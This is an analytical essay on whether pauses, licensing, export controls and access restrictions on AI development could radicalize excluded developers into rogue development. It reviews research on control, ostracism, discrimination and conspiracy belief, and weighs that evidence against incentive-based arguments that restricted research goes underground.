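# Restrictions on AI Development and the Radicalization of Excluded Developers

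## The claim, its steps and its terms

Governments can restrict artificial intelligence by halting the training of the most powerful models, requiring a licence to train them, or banning the sale of advanced chips to certain countries. Companies can restrict it by refusing to let some customers use their models. Proposals for such measures have multiplied. The EA Forum's *AI moratorium* page lists many, including a US bill of September 2026 from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI.

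Most restrictions on AI development exclude someone. One worry is that a developer who may not build what others are building could come to see the rule as a plot, and then break it for that reason. Radicalization here means coming to accept or use illegal or dangerous means for a cause. Rogue development is development that knowingly breaks a restriction, openly or in secret. The worry combines a hypothesis about the psychology of conspiracy belief with one about enforcement, and the two are easier to judge separately.

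### Five steps

1. A restriction shuts a developer out while others carry on, or seem to. This fails if the rule binds everyone alike and everyone can check that it does.
2. The developer feels powerless, uncertain or rejected. This fails if there is an appeal that works, or a lawful substitute for whatever the rule took away.
3. The developer explains the exclusion by a secret, ill-intentioned plot. This fails if a duller explanation wins out, such as rivals' lobbying, official incompetence or an honest disagreement about risk.
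4. The plot makes breaking the rule seem justified. This fails if the believer sues, campaigns, grumbles online or gives up.
5. The developer has the means to act. This fails for anyone without enough chips, money and skilled staff.

All five steps have to hold for the same developer. Suppose a rule excludes 1,000 developers, and half of those who arrive at each step go on to the next. About 62 would reach step five. The one-half is arbitrary, and the steps are probably not independent, since a developer with a lot of money and hardware has less reason to feel powerless. Rogue development can be rare among excluded developers and still matter if the few who attempt it can build something dangerous, so the claim depends heavily on step five.

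In a case from July 2026, the chain stopped early. According to MINT Research (2026), safety filters on commercial AI models blocked forensic work by security responders at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The responders switched to a lawful substitute, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run).

### Telling a plot from a complaint

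In *Reasons to Believe*, Biddlestone, Green and colleagues (2024) define a conspiracy theory as an allegation that two or more people have secretly colluded to bring about a nefarious outcome, in a matter of public interest that is not, or not yet, public knowledge. The words "not yet" allow for the conspiracy theories that turn out to be true. A conspiratorial explanation is narrower. It attributes one's own exclusion to a secret, ill-intentioned plot when the evidence does not support one. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers regulation to serve itself, for example by keeping rivals out. It can happen openly, through lobbying and published comments on draft rules, and a developer who complains of it may be right.

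To separate these, it helps to ask whether the speaker alleges secrecy, whether they allege malice, what evidence they offer, and what would change their mind.

Tern is an invented start-up with thirty staff. It applies for a licence to train a model above a legal size threshold. The regulator refuses, citing weak protection against theft, and a month later licenses two large companies. Tern's founder could explain these decisions in at least three ways.

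| | "They lobbied for rules only they can afford" | "They made a private deal, and I have a document" | "It was a plot, and the refusal proves it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Malice? | No, only self-interest | Yes, a plan to ruin newcomers | Yes, a plan to control everyone |
| Evidence | Published submissions whose wording reappears in the rule | A leaked diary entry for an undisclosed meeting | The refusal, and the absence of any record |
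| What would change the founder's mind? | Licences for other small firms | Minutes showing that the meeting concerned something else | Nothing, since each denial counts as more proof |

The left-hand complaint is about regulatory capture. The middle one is a conspiracy theory with thin but real evidence, and a journalist might reasonably look into it. Only the right-hand one is a conspiratorial explanation. We can therefore use the questions about secrecy and malice to identify what kind of claim the founder is making, and the questions about evidence and change of mind to judge how well the founder is reasoning. People also move between these complaints. For example, a founder could start with the left-hand one and end up with the right-hand one after two unanswered appeals.

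A founder who correctly believes that competitors wrote the rule may feel just as entitled to ignore it as one who imagines a conspiracy. This complicates the claim, because step four can then follow from an accurate grievance. A regulator who calls every complaint about self-interest a conspiracy theory will also sometimes dismiss a true one.

### Who restricts, and who is left out

Some kinds of restriction invite more suspicion than others. A pause halts AI development above some threshold, for a fixed or indefinite period, and nominally applies to everyone. It creates excluded developers only if someone else continues or seems to, such as a military laboratory or a country outside the agreement. Under a licensing system, some applicants are approved and others refused. Those approved are often large existing companies, so licensing naturally attracts complaints of regulatory capture.

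Export controls restrict access by country. The government that imposes them usually gives its strategic reasons in public, so an excluded firm can explain its position by pointing to officially hostile policy, without supposing a hidden plot. Company access decisions are the least formal of the four. A company can cut off a customer quickly, and may do so without giving reasons or offering an appeal. This affects procedural fairness, meaning whether people think a decision came from a fair process, with reasons, consistency and a chance to be heard.

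The five steps apply only to restraint that one actor imposes on another, because a company that drops out of the race by its own choice excludes nobody. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, draws a related distinction between individual restraint, where one developer slows down alone, and collective restraint, where several slow down through agreement or outside pressure.

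Excluded developers also differ in kind, which weakens the claim. Psychologists study individuals, who can literally feel powerless or rejected. A firm decides through executives, investors and lawyers, any of whom can veto a crime. A state programme answers to ministers and generals, who have intelligence services and strategic aims of their own. From individuals to firms to states, the means to build advanced AI grow while the psychological findings apply less well. A single leader's suspicions can still steer a firm or a government, but showing that requires evidence about that leader rather than findings about the average study volunteer.

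### What an aggrieved developer could build

Training a leading model takes large numbers of specialised chips. Carlsmith counts this dependence, together with the chips' narrow supply chain, as a significant source of leverage for anyone trying to restrain AI. *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026) summarises Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements. The post concludes that a pause seems enforceable as long as a training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip). Active concealment may raise that threshold, since a careful violator could hide a larger cluster.

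An individual with a grudge does not have 10,000 such chips, or the building, power supply and engineers needed to use them. Even someone with enough money would have to involve suppliers, landlords and employees, any of whom could reveal the project. On these figures, the claim fails at step five for lone developers, at least for those trying to build new frontier models. Modifying an open-weight model is much cheaper, so an individual's grievance could have practical effects there.

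The barrier also falls over time. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett (2023) pointed out that the price of computation had halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. Barnett also cited a highly uncertain estimate that, in computer vision, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every nine months. If that rate held for large models, a run that needed 100,000 chips at the start of a pause would need 10,000 about two and a half years later. The estimate is old and comes from one branch of AI, so this timing is unreliable, but a long restriction that does nothing about chips or algorithms still lets more people reach step five every year.

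### The older prediction: work goes underground

Long before the current disputes, people predicted that restrictions would drive research out of sight, and their arguments didn't rely on psychology. In 2000 Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called for the "relinquishment" of research on self-replicating technologies. Kurzweil (2000), an inventor and forecaster, answered in *Promise and Peril* that abandoning broad fields would only push them underground, where neither ethics nor regulation would reach them and "less stable, less responsible practitioners" would have the expertise to themselves. He objected to broad bans but accepted narrow ones, such as a ban on building machines that can replicate in a natural environment.

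The AI version took shape in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, uses the letter as an example of how little appeals achieve when each laboratory may think itself more careful than its competitors. The Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on pausing that September, and *AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose, 2023) stated the prediction most fully. Belrose expected that if some Western countries paused, illegal laboratories inside them would rent computing power remotely from countries that had not. The least safety-conscious researchers would go to work for foreign laboratories, perhaps without leaving home, and legal laboratories would exploit loopholes in the definition of a "frontier" model. The mechanism is selection, because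 the rule removes cautious people from the field and leaves it to less cautious people. Barnett made a similar argument about states, comparing a country that defects from a ban to a tax haven, but with much more to gain.

Critics replied that Belrose was attacking a proposal few people supported. They wanted a temporary pause leading to an international agreement with inspections, and they cited nuclear non-proliferation as an imperfect regime that still works fairly well. Belrose thought such an agreement very unlikely, and opposed it even if it could succeed, because enforcing it might bring permanent tyranny. This second objection does not depend on the risk of underground laboratories, and it would still apply even if the critics are right about enforcement.

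A better answer appears in a later exchange under the forum post *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire*. The plan is the ban on developing superintelligence proposed in a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The post warns that an underground laboratory might win the race during the prohibition. One reply separates the chance that a secret project exists from the chance that it wins. A moratorium should lower the first, because controls make chips and staff harder to gather, but a bad moratorium may raise the second, because the leading developers have stopped. This seems right, and it means that the effect of a ban depends on how well it is enforced. The two sides then found that they really disagreed about how hard superintelligence is to build. The post's author thinks it is fairly easy, and the respondent expects it to need vast resources.

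The same post comes close to the full five-step claim. In the discussion, its author predicts "ideologically driven rebellions against the ban", perhaps covert ones, and says that enforcement prone to abuse will create distrust. But the rebels in this forecast act because they disagree sharply about the dangers of AI, and they don't need to believe in a plot. Carlsmith similarly says that in a race between developers, an actor who thinks the risks aren't real may rush ahead regardless of what others do.

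Experts have raised the underground objection in a related debate. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 specialists on computer systems capable of subjective experience. Participants' arguments against a moratorium on creating such systems until 2040 included "underground development risks" and public backlash. Only 8 of the 65 who rated the moratorium thought it a bad idea, but that is weak evidence of how much weight participants gave the objection, because they were instructed to set enforcement aside.

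The underground prediction is the main rival to the conspiracy claim in any real case. Profit, strategic advantage or disbelief in the danger can explain a secret laboratory, and a hidden project looks much the same from outside whatever its founders believe. Some observations would distinguish the two explanations. If self-interest is the cause, violations should be most common where developers have the most to gain, and penalties should reduce them more than courteous treatment does. If belief in a plot is the cause, some developers with little to gain should also break the rule, and a fairer procedure should reduce violations even when the potential gain stays the same. If developers begin to talk of a plot only after they break the rule, that talk looks like an excuse.

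### Reading the evidence

None of the works named so far tested the five steps on AI developers. Belrose, Barnett and Kurzweil argued from incentives and history. A direct test would measure what developers believe before and after a restriction shuts them out, and then track what they do. The available psychological evidence concerns conspiracy belief in general and mostly consists of two kinds of statistics.

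Surveys usually report the correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two measures are related across people, with 0 meaning no straight-line relation. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other, so an r of .16 corresponds to less than 3 percent.

Experiments often report d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. A d of 0.2 is conventionally considered small. It means that the average member of the higher-scoring group scores above roughly 58 percent of the lower-scoring group.

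Powerlessness and conspiracy belief may be correlated because feeling powerless leads people to the belief, because the belief makes people feel powerless, or because a past betrayal produces both. An experiment that makes randomly chosen participants feel powerless can separate these possibilities, though only for the mild and brief feelings that a laboratory can induce.

Biddlestone and colleagues pooled 971 effect sizes from 279 studies with 137,406 participants. Conspiracy belief correlated with epistemic motives (the need for knowledge and certainty) at r = .14, and with both existential motives (the need for security and control) and social motives (the need to think well of oneself and one's groups, and to belong) at r = .16. These categories only loosely match the uncertainty, powerlessness and rejection in step two. For instance, the epistemic category also includes thinking styles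 and reasoning ability, and the existential category combines personal control (the sense that one can direct one's own life) with political control (the sense that one can influence government and institutions). Results varied considerably across studies, and the links were weaker in experiments than in correlational studies, though still statistically significant.

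## Experiments on loss of control and uncertainty

Compensatory control theory explains how losing control could make a person suspicious. It holds that people need to feel that the world is orderly, and that this feeling comes partly from their ability to influence events. When they lose that ability, they can recover a sense of order by deciding that someone else is in charge, or by finding connections between events that had seemed unrelated. Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt (2020), in *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?*, illustrate this with a tornado. Someone who noticed unusually long aircraft trails the day before may conclude that the government sprayed chemicals to cause the storm. This belief gives the person no more power over tornadoes, but it lets them see the storm as deliberate rather than accidental.

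Experiments on other beliefs fit the theory. Kay and colleagues (2008) found that threatening participants' sense of control increased their belief in God, but only when God was described as controlling events rather than as having created the world. Sullivan and colleagues (2010) reported that people whose control is under threat attribute more influence to their enemies. This may also apply to excluded developers, who usually have real competitors whose influence they could exaggerate.

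Belief in a hostile conspiracy is an odd source of comfort, though. Stojanov and colleagues point out that people can also restore a sense of order through religion, science, trust in government or a belief in progress, none of which requires thinking that powerful people mean them harm. A conspiracy theory also implies that familiar institutions are a sham, which could make the world feel less orderly. They therefore expect people to turn to conspiracy theories only as a last resort. Excluded developers may be closer to that last resort than most people, since the government that would normally reassure them is the one that shut them out.

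### Patterns in noise

The best-known evidence for the theory comes from *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception* (Whitson and Galinsky, 2008), which reports six experiments on whether people who lack control see patterns that aren't there. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Loss of control leads people to seek order through superstition, ritual* (2008), Whitson and Galinsky reasoned that someone with little control may come to believe that unseen mechanisms are at work.

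In one experiment, participants looked at grainy pictures, half of which concealed a faint object such as a chair or Saturn. Everyone found about 95 percent of the hidden objects. But participants whom the researchers had made to feel less in control also "saw" objects in 43 percent of the pictures that held only random dots (Kellogg School of Management, 2008). People who lacked control were also more likely to find false correlations in stock-market information and to develop superstitions.

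The fourth experiment is the most relevant to conspiracy belief. Participants who recalled a situation in which they had lacked control were more likely to suspect a conspiracy when they then read ambiguous stories. In one story, described in Mind Hacks' *Feeling out of control sparks magical thinking* (2008), the owners of three construction firms stay at the same guest house one weekend, and the firms then all charge more. The effect went away if participants first had a chance to affirm values they held dear. National Geographic's *Lacking control drives false conclusions, conspiracy theories and superstitions* reports that they then behaved like people who had thought about being in control. This suggests that the suspicion came from a threatened need, which something unrelated to the original loss of control can satisfy.

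The construction story is a flawed test because it is quite reasonable to suspect a price-fixing deal after such a weekend. The same problem affects van Prooijen and Acker (2015), who asked people about claims concerning the building of Amsterdam's North-South metro line, for example that city councillors had taken money from construction companies to set the plan in motion. Participants with less control endorsed such claims more than those who felt in control. Stojanov and colleagues object that these claims describe political corruption, which is more plausible and narrower in scope than a typical conspiracy theory. They cite evidence that belief in corruption and belief in conspiracy theories are distinct.

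This objection only partly applies to excluded developers. A start-up that loses a licence is much more likely to suspect that officials favoured a rival than that a secret cabal rules the world, so the metro items are closer to the suspicion at issue than questions about world government are. But a suspicion of favouritism may be correct, so an experiment that increases it does not show that loss of control makes people reason badly.

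Sample size is a more serious problem. National Geographic notes that Whitson and Galinsky acknowledged how few people took part in each experiment. A study's power is its chance of detecting a real effect. Stojanov and colleagues calculate a power of 0.17 for Whitson and Galinsky's first experiment and 0.22 for van Prooijen and Acker's, assuming a true effect of 0.2, which they give as the average in psychology research. About four in five such experiments would miss a real effect of that size. When studies are this small and journals prefer to publish those that find an effect, the published effects tend to be exaggerated or spurious.

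Larger studies did not find this effect. Nyhan and Zeitzoff (2018) reminded participants in the Middle East and North Africa of a lack of control and found no change in their conspiracy beliefs. Their study had a power of 0.88 on the same assumption. Hart and Graether (2018), with a power of 0.52, also found no change. Van Elk and Lodder (2018) reported that such manipulations do not increase illusory pattern perception, which casts doubt on the result with the grainy pictures.

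### Six studies that found no effect

Stojanov and colleagues then tested the theory in six online studies, with 1,712 people in the final analyses. For Study 1, they recruited 301 workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and told them the study was about memory. They asked one group to describe an event they had no control over, using instructions worded as in Whitson and Galinsky. Another group described an event they had complete control over, and a neutral group described the previous night's dinner. Participants then answered seven questions about how much control they had over their lives, on a scale from 1 to 4, and rated seven general statements about powerful entities secretly steering events, on a scale from 1 to 7.

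The researchers analysed 272 participants after excluding people who had failed an attention check, admitted to unreliable answers or guessed the study's purpose. The writing task lowered felt control, which averaged 2.64 in the low-control group and 2.96 in the neutral group. Contrary to the prediction, conspiracy belief was slightly lower in the low-control group, at 3.66, than in the neutral group (3.99) or the high-control group (3.84), though these differences were small enough to be chance. Across all participants, however, those who felt less in control tended to believe more in conspiracies, with a correlation of −0.24.

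The later studies checked possible excuses for this result:

- Study 2 used a different task, in which people listed ten situations that they could or could not control. Conspiracy belief again did not differ between the groups, although the task barely changed felt control.
- Study 3 dropped the questions about felt control, in case answering them had restored it.
- Study 4 replaced the general statements with fifteen specific conspiracy theories, and the averages were 3.27 with low control and 3.31 without.
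- Study 5 compared theories that involve a controlling agent, such as Russia starting the hippie movement to weaken America, with equally believable theories that do not. Low control increased belief in neither kind.

Study 6 comes closest to the situation of an excluded developer, because it combined a loss of control with doubts about government. Some participants read about the competent official response to Hurricane Irma in 2017, and others about the disastrous response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005. If people suspect plots when their usual source of order fails, those who had recalled a lack of control and then read about Katrina should have been the most suspicious. They averaged 4.16, almost the same as the 4.15 for participants who had recalled something neutral and read about Irma. Because the study varied the government's competence rather than its hostility, it leaves open how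 people respond to an authority that has deliberately shut them out.

Pooling all the studies except Study 2, the researchers estimated an effect of d = −0.03, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.13. *Does lack of control lead to conspiracy beliefs?* (Stojanov and Halberstadt, 2020) also combined 45 effect sizes from 23 published and unpublished studies by many teams, including these six. The overall effect was d = −0.05 and not statistically significant. The effect did not depend on how the experimenters had threatened control, whether they had checked that the threat worked, or whether the participants were students or online workers.

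The predicted effect appeared more often when experimenters asked about specific conspiracy theories than when they asked about general beliefs. Similarly, in a field study by Stojanov's team, people who had lived through a series of tornadoes endorsed conspiracy theories about the weather more than other conspiracy theories, and the difference had shrunk three months after the tornado season. A developer who loses a licence might also become suspicious of the regulator, at least for a while, without becoming more inclined to believe in conspiracies generally. Most of these experiments would miss such a change, because the experimenters asked about subjects unrelated to the loss.

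### How the correlation survives

If making people feel powerless does not make them suspicious, a common cause such as anxiety could explain why powerless people are more suspicious on average. In a hypothetical sample of 100 anxious and 100 calm people, 60 percent of the anxious people feel powerless and 60 percent suspect plots, while both figures are 20 percent for the calm people. Within each group, powerlessness and suspicion are unrelated. In total, 80 people feel powerless, and 40 of them (50 percent) suspect plots. Of the 120 who feel in control, 40 (33 percent) do. The correlation is about .17 even though neither feeling causes the other, so making people feel powerless by having them write about a bad day would not make them more suspicious. Besides anxiety, Stojanov and colleagues list stress, low self-esteem, uncertainty and paranoia as possible common causes.

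Conspiracy theories could also cause people to feel powerless. In Jolley and Douglas (2014), people who were shown conspiracy theories about vaccines then felt more powerless than people who had read material against such theories. This fits poorly with compensatory control theory, because a belief that restored people's sense of control should make them feel less powerless.

A third possibility is that the experiments were too weak. In Study 1, the writing task lowered felt control by about d = 0.6 compared with the neutral group. If the correlation of −0.24 were entirely causal, that drop would raise conspiracy belief by only about d = 0.14 (0.6 × 0.24). Study 1 could reliably detect only differences more than twice as large. The pooled interval from the online studies ends at 0.13, so it only narrowly excludes this effect. The experiments rule out a large effect of a brief reminder, but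 they provide much less evidence about a small effect or the effect of losing control for months.

A long-running survey can partly fill this gap. *Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?* (Albath et al., 2024) used four yearly waves of a New Zealand panel with 55,269 respondents to test whether people who felt less in control than usual one year showed a rise in conspiracy belief the next. They did, but only slightly. Someone who felt one point less in control than usual, on a seven-point scale, scored about 0.05 points higher on conspiracy belief a year later. People whose conspiracy belief was higher than usual also felt less in control the following year.

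This supports the idea that powerlessness and suspicion slowly reinforce each other, but the study was not an experiment, and something else that changed during the year could have driven both. The results also don't fully fit the idea that people adopt conspiracy theories to satisfy frustrated needs, because people who found their lives more meaningful than usual also became slightly more suspicious a year later. The panel measured conspiracy belief with a single question about whether authorities often hide the truth about major world events.

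Most of the data also come from the COVID-19 pandemic. Albath and co-authors acknowledge that respondents may have begun to read the questions about control as questions about pandemic restrictions. One question was whether other people have too much power over important parts of the respondent's life. The answers may therefore reflect resentment of rules as well as a general sense of helplessness, and the difference is important for excluded developers.

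### Personal control and political control

Suppose that Tern, the invented start-up, loses its computers, either because a fire destroys them or because a regulator orders Tern to switch them off. The founder loses control over the company's future in both cases, so a theory about general loss of control predicts suspicion in both. Unlike the fire, the regulator's order also takes away a freedom and shows the founder how little influence Tern has over government.

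The best evidence for treating personal and political control separately comes from Biddlestone and colleagues' meta-analysis, described earlier, which covered studies up to July 2020. Personal control correlated with conspiracy belief at only r = .04, which was not statistically significant. When they analysed personal control without the other motives, the correlation was .06, which was significant but still very small. The link with low political control was significantly stronger. They suggest that earlier meta-analyses found a clearer effect of control because they had mixed the two types. For example, CREST's *Meta-analysis of psychological, cognitive and personality correlates*, from a British research centre on security threats, lists perceived control as the only factor that protected against conspiracy belief, with a small effect.

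The table lists the candidates with the size labels used by Biddlestone and colleagues, who call an r of .10 small, .20 medium and .30 large. The last column shows whether they would expect a positive link in nearly any new study. They would not expect this for about 90 percent of the motives they examined, because results varied so much between studies.

| Motive | What it means | Link with conspiracy belief | Positive in nearly any new study? |
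|---|---|---|---|
| Low personal control | Little say over one's own life | Not significant (r = .04) | No |
| Low political control | Little influence over government and institutions | Medium | Yes |
| Powerlessness | A sense that one's actions make no difference | Medium to large | No |
| Political alienation | Estrangement from society and its norms | Medium to large | Yes |
| Uncertainty about what is true | Discomfort at not knowing | Small to medium | No |
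| Existential uncertainty | Insecurity about one's situation | Not significant | No |
| Reactance | The urge to reassert a freedom that one feels has been taken away | Medium to large | Yes |

Low political control, political alienation and reactance stand out, and a restriction on AI could plausibly provoke all three. If a restriction makes developers suspicious, it is probably because they feel politically powerless or deprived of a freedom, rather than because their general sense of control has fallen. Compensating them in an unrelated way, such as with a grant for other work, might therefore do little to reduce their suspicion.

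The routes to radicalization would differ between developers. A domestic start-up could lose whatever influence it thought it had over its own government. A foreign company never had much influence over the government that restricts it, so losing a freedom is the more plausible trigger. A large domestic company with lobbyists may lose a freedom while keeping its political influence.

The evidence on uncertainty is harder to interpret. People who dislike not knowing are somewhat more inclined to believe in conspiracies, but the results vary a lot between studies, and Biddlestone and colleagues doubt how well they would replicate. Their main analysis found no significant link between conspiracy belief and a general wish for structure and clear answers. Marchlewska and colleagues (2017) found such a link only when people were uncertain and a conspiratorial explanation came easily to mind. On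 that account, an unexplained refusal would be most likely to produce suspicion in a community where a story about a plot is already circulating, while a developer working alone who has heard no such story might just remain puzzled.

### Weak points in the political explanation

The main weakness is the lack of causal evidence. Across all the motives that Biddlestone and colleagues examined, effects in experiments were about half as large as those in correlational studies. The experimental evidence is weaker still for political control, powerlessness, alienation and reactance, the motives that look most promising. Biddlestone and colleagues classify the first three as external threats and reactance as a social motive, and for both categories the link was significant in correlational studies but not in experiments. Few experiments existed for most of the individual motives, so these null results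 mainly reflect a lack of testing. But personal control looks weak partly because researchers have tested it so often, and political control might look just as weak after the same number of experiments.

Reverse causation is also especially plausible here, since someone who believes that a secret group runs the country will naturally report having no influence over it. The questionnaires may also partly measure the same thing. A common scale of conspiracy mentality, a general tendency to see plots, includes the statement "Those at the top do whatever they want", and a person could agree with this because they feel politically powerless. This overlap is probably only part of the explanation, because conspiracy mentality had weaker links with feeling threatened and powerless than beliefs that particular groups conspire did. If overlap explained everything, conspiracy mentality should have had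 the strongest links.

The correlation with reactance is similarly ambiguous. It may mean that some people resent rules and distrust authorities in general, rather than that a particular rule makes a previously trusting person suspicious. People with this general distrust may be common among start-up founders. If so, a regulator would face suspicious developers whatever it did, and a restriction would only give them something specific to be suspicious about.

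The results also depend on how researchers classify the motives. Biddlestone and colleagues counted estrangement from society as political alienation and put isolation from other people in a different category. In a separate meta-analysis, Bowes and colleagues (2023) combined the two and found no significant link with conspiracy belief, although their estimate was similar in size. CREST rates the effect of alienation as small and that of anomie, the feeling that society is breaking down, as moderate.

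The volunteers in these studies were largely students, online workers and members of the public, mostly in rich Western countries, and AI developers may react differently. Links were weaker among students than among other participants, so results from one group don't fully apply to another. Poor reasoning ability had a medium-to-large link with conspiracy belief, and people who can train advanced models probably reason better than average, so they may be less susceptible. However, starting an AI company takes a good deal of confidence, and overconfidence could make developers more susceptible. Biddlestone and colleagues cite work by Pennycook and colleagues (2022) suggesting that overconfident people deliberate less about their beliefs.

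Conspiracy belief is also hard to change. Albath et al. cite a study by Williams et al. (2024) in which stable differences between people accounted for about 91 percent of the variation in belief across seven monthly surveys. How suspicious a developer was before a restriction would therefore probably predict their later beliefs better than how the restriction affected them.

The average experimental effect in the meta-analysis was very small, which on the scale used there means an r of around .05, or a d of about 0.1. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 developers would be highly suspicious without a restriction, that suspicion follows a bell curve, and that the restriction raises everyone's suspicion by this amount. By a rough calculation, the number of highly suspicious developers would rise to about 119. A real and lasting exclusion could have a larger effect than a laboratory exercise, or developers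 could be more resistant than the volunteers. The average could also be small because a few people react strongly while most hardly react, and those few would matter most for rogue development.

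## Studies of exclusion, conspiracy belief and rule-breaking

An excluded developer loses control and also learns that other people do not want them to take part. Psychologists call ignoring people or shutting them out "ostracism." If ostracism makes people suspicious, it could lead a developer to step three of the chain, belief in a plot. Separate studies of what believers are willing to do are relevant to whether the developer then reaches step four, the belief that breaking the rule is justified.

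### Rejection and suspicion

Poon, Chen and Wong (2020) ran four studies with a total of 643 participants. In the first, according to Dame Magazine's *The brain science behind conspiracy theories* (2020), they asked 211 American Mechanical Turk workers about their experiences of ostracism, how vulnerable they felt and whether they agreed with various conspiracy theories. Those who reported more ostracism felt more vulnerable and were more likely to endorse a conspiracy theory.

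This correlation could also arise because conspiracy belief leads to exclusion, since people may avoid someone who keeps talking about plots. *Connecting Conspiracy Beliefs and Experiences of Social Exclusion* (2024), a chapter in a book on exclusion and extremism, discusses both this possibility and the usual one, that exclusion leads to conspiracy belief. Experiments can separate the two, and Poon describes two such experiments in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP). In one, participants created a social media profile and connected with 11 people. The researchers led some to think that five people had "liked" the profile, and others that only one had. In the other, a third of the participants wrote about a time they had been ostracized, while the rest wrote about physical pain or a visit to a supermarket. The comparison with pain helps to separate the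 effect of rejection from that of unpleasant experiences in general.

In both experiments, ostracised participants felt more vulnerable and believed more strongly in conspiracy theories, such as those about the death of Princess Diana and the assassination of Martin Luther King. In another study, ostracised participants who had reflected on their core values endorsed fewer conspiracy theories than those who had not. Whitson and Galinsky reported that affirming values had a similar effect after a loss of control.

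These experiments are small. The three later studies had about 144 participants each on average. Two groups of 72 give a good chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.5, but not d = 0.2. The early experiments on control were also small, and larger ones did not confirm their results. As in most of the control experiments, the researchers asked about subjects unrelated to the loss, so they would have missed any suspicion participants felt toward the people who excluded them.

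In a related study, described in Princeton SPIA's *Social Exclusion Leads to Conspiratorial Thinking, Study Finds* (2017), participants rated three beliefs: that pharmaceutical companies withhold cures, that governments use subliminal messages, and that events in the Bermuda Triangle are evidence of paranormal activity. The first two allege hidden wrongdoing, but the third involves no conspirators. An effect on these answers could therefore partly reflect a taste for strange explanations rather than distrust of anyone.

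### When inclusion raised suspicion

Van Prooijen (2016), in *Sometimes inclusion breeds suspicion*, predicted nearly the opposite, that inclusion would make people more suspicious than exclusion would, but only if they felt uncertain about themselves. PsyPost's *Self-uncertainty and belongingness predict belief in conspiracy theories* (2016) describes the two studies. In Study 1, 84 students answered questions about how stable their self-esteem was, then imagined that other people included or excluded them. They then read factual information and answered questions such as whether various institutions lie about global warming. In Study 2, 81 students first recalled a time they had felt either certain or uncertain about themselves. The questions in this study concerned oil companies and the financial crisis.

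Both studies supported the prediction. Among students who felt uncertain about themselves, those who imagined inclusion were more suspicious than those who imagined exclusion. Among the other students, imagining inclusion or exclusion made no difference. *A Psychological Profile of Conspiracy Theorists*, by Jacobs, quotes Van Prooijen's explanation that conspiracy beliefs come from "a genuine concern for other people that are victimized". In his view, someone who feels part of a group worries more about what powerful people may be doing to it.

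Poon's results and van Prooijen's can both be true, because people can be excluded from one group and included in another. A founder whom a regulator has refused has been rejected, but may also have many friends among other refused founders, and so have a group to worry about. On this reading, a close community of excluded developers would be more suspicious than the same developers would be if they had never met. The evidence is weak, though, because Study 2 had only about 20 students for each combination of certainty and inclusion, too few to give much confidence in a result that depends on both.

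Pooling the studies does not settle whether social exclusion is linked to conspiracy belief. In the meta-analysis by Biddlestone and colleagues, the link was not significant until they removed an outlier, van Prooijen's result. The correlation then rose to r = .21 (95 percent confidence interval .11 to .32). Removing that result is reasonable because it measures how exclusion and uncertainty combine rather than the effect of exclusion alone. But it is also the main evidence that exclusion doesn't always raise suspicion, so the pooled figure makes the research look more consistent than it is. Few studies contributed to the figure, and Biddlestone and colleagues estimated that fewer than 80 percent of the significant findings on exclusion would replicate.

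The New Zealand panel shows roughly how large the effect is outside the laboratory. Albath and co-authors measured belonging with three questions, including whether respondents felt like outsiders. Someone who felt one point less belonging than usual, on a seven-point scale, scored about 0.02 points higher on conspiracy belief a year later, less than half the already small figure for control. Changes in conspiracy belief did not predict later changes in belonging, so there is no sign that believers gradually lost their friends. The three questions were not very consistent with one another, which may have hidden part of the effect. People who generally felt that they didn't belong believed more in conspiracies, but that is a lasting difference between people, and a restriction may have little effect on it.

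### Unfair treatment

CREST's *Conspiracy Theories and Extremism* summarises the meta-analysis mentioned earlier for its result on perceived control. In that analysis, perceived discrimination had by far the strongest correlation with conspiracy belief of any psychological, cognitive or personality factor (r = .54). Relative deprivation, the feeling of being worse off than others, correlated at only .12.

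A founder who merely has fewer chips than a rival is relatively deprived, while one who thinks the rules single out people like them perceives discrimination. If these results carry over to AI developers, the second founder is much more likely to suspect a plot. An export control based on nationality is closer to discrimination than a size threshold that applies to everyone, even if both keep the same chips from a developer.

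Dolan (2024), in *Two distinct forms of isolation predict belief in conspiracy theories*, reports a study in which alienation and existential isolation (the sense that nobody else shares one's experience of the world) predicted conspiracy belief, but loneliness did not. A developer with plenty of company could therefore still be at risk, and inviting excluded developers to conferences might not help much.

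The .54 may be a misprint, because the guide gives a confidence interval from .54 to .68, which puts the estimate at the very bottom. CREST describes the underlying paper as submitted rather than published. The studies behind it are cross-sectional, measuring everything at one time, so they cannot show which came first. As with political control, the two questionnaires may partly measure the same thing. The discrimination may also be real, and a person who has experienced it has some grounds for distrust. CREST recommends reducing both real and perceived discrimination.

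### From belief to intention

The best-known survey on what believers are willing to do is the work of Rottweiler and Gill, in *Conspiracy Beliefs and Violent Extremist Intentions*, who used telephone interviews with a representative sample of 1,502 people in Germany. People with a stronger conspiracy mentality reported stronger violent extremist intentions, and the strength of this link depended on three other traits:

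- It was stronger in people with high self-efficacy, meaning confidence in their ability to handle difficult tasks.
- It was stronger in people with low self-control.
- It was weaker in people who felt morally bound by the law.

Rottweiler and Gill suggest that confident conspiracy believers may feel more able to use violence to redress their grievances. This is worrying because many AI developers are presumably confident in their abilities. However, Rottweiler and Gill write in their summary that conspiracy belief "leads to" violent intentions, which a single survey cannot show.

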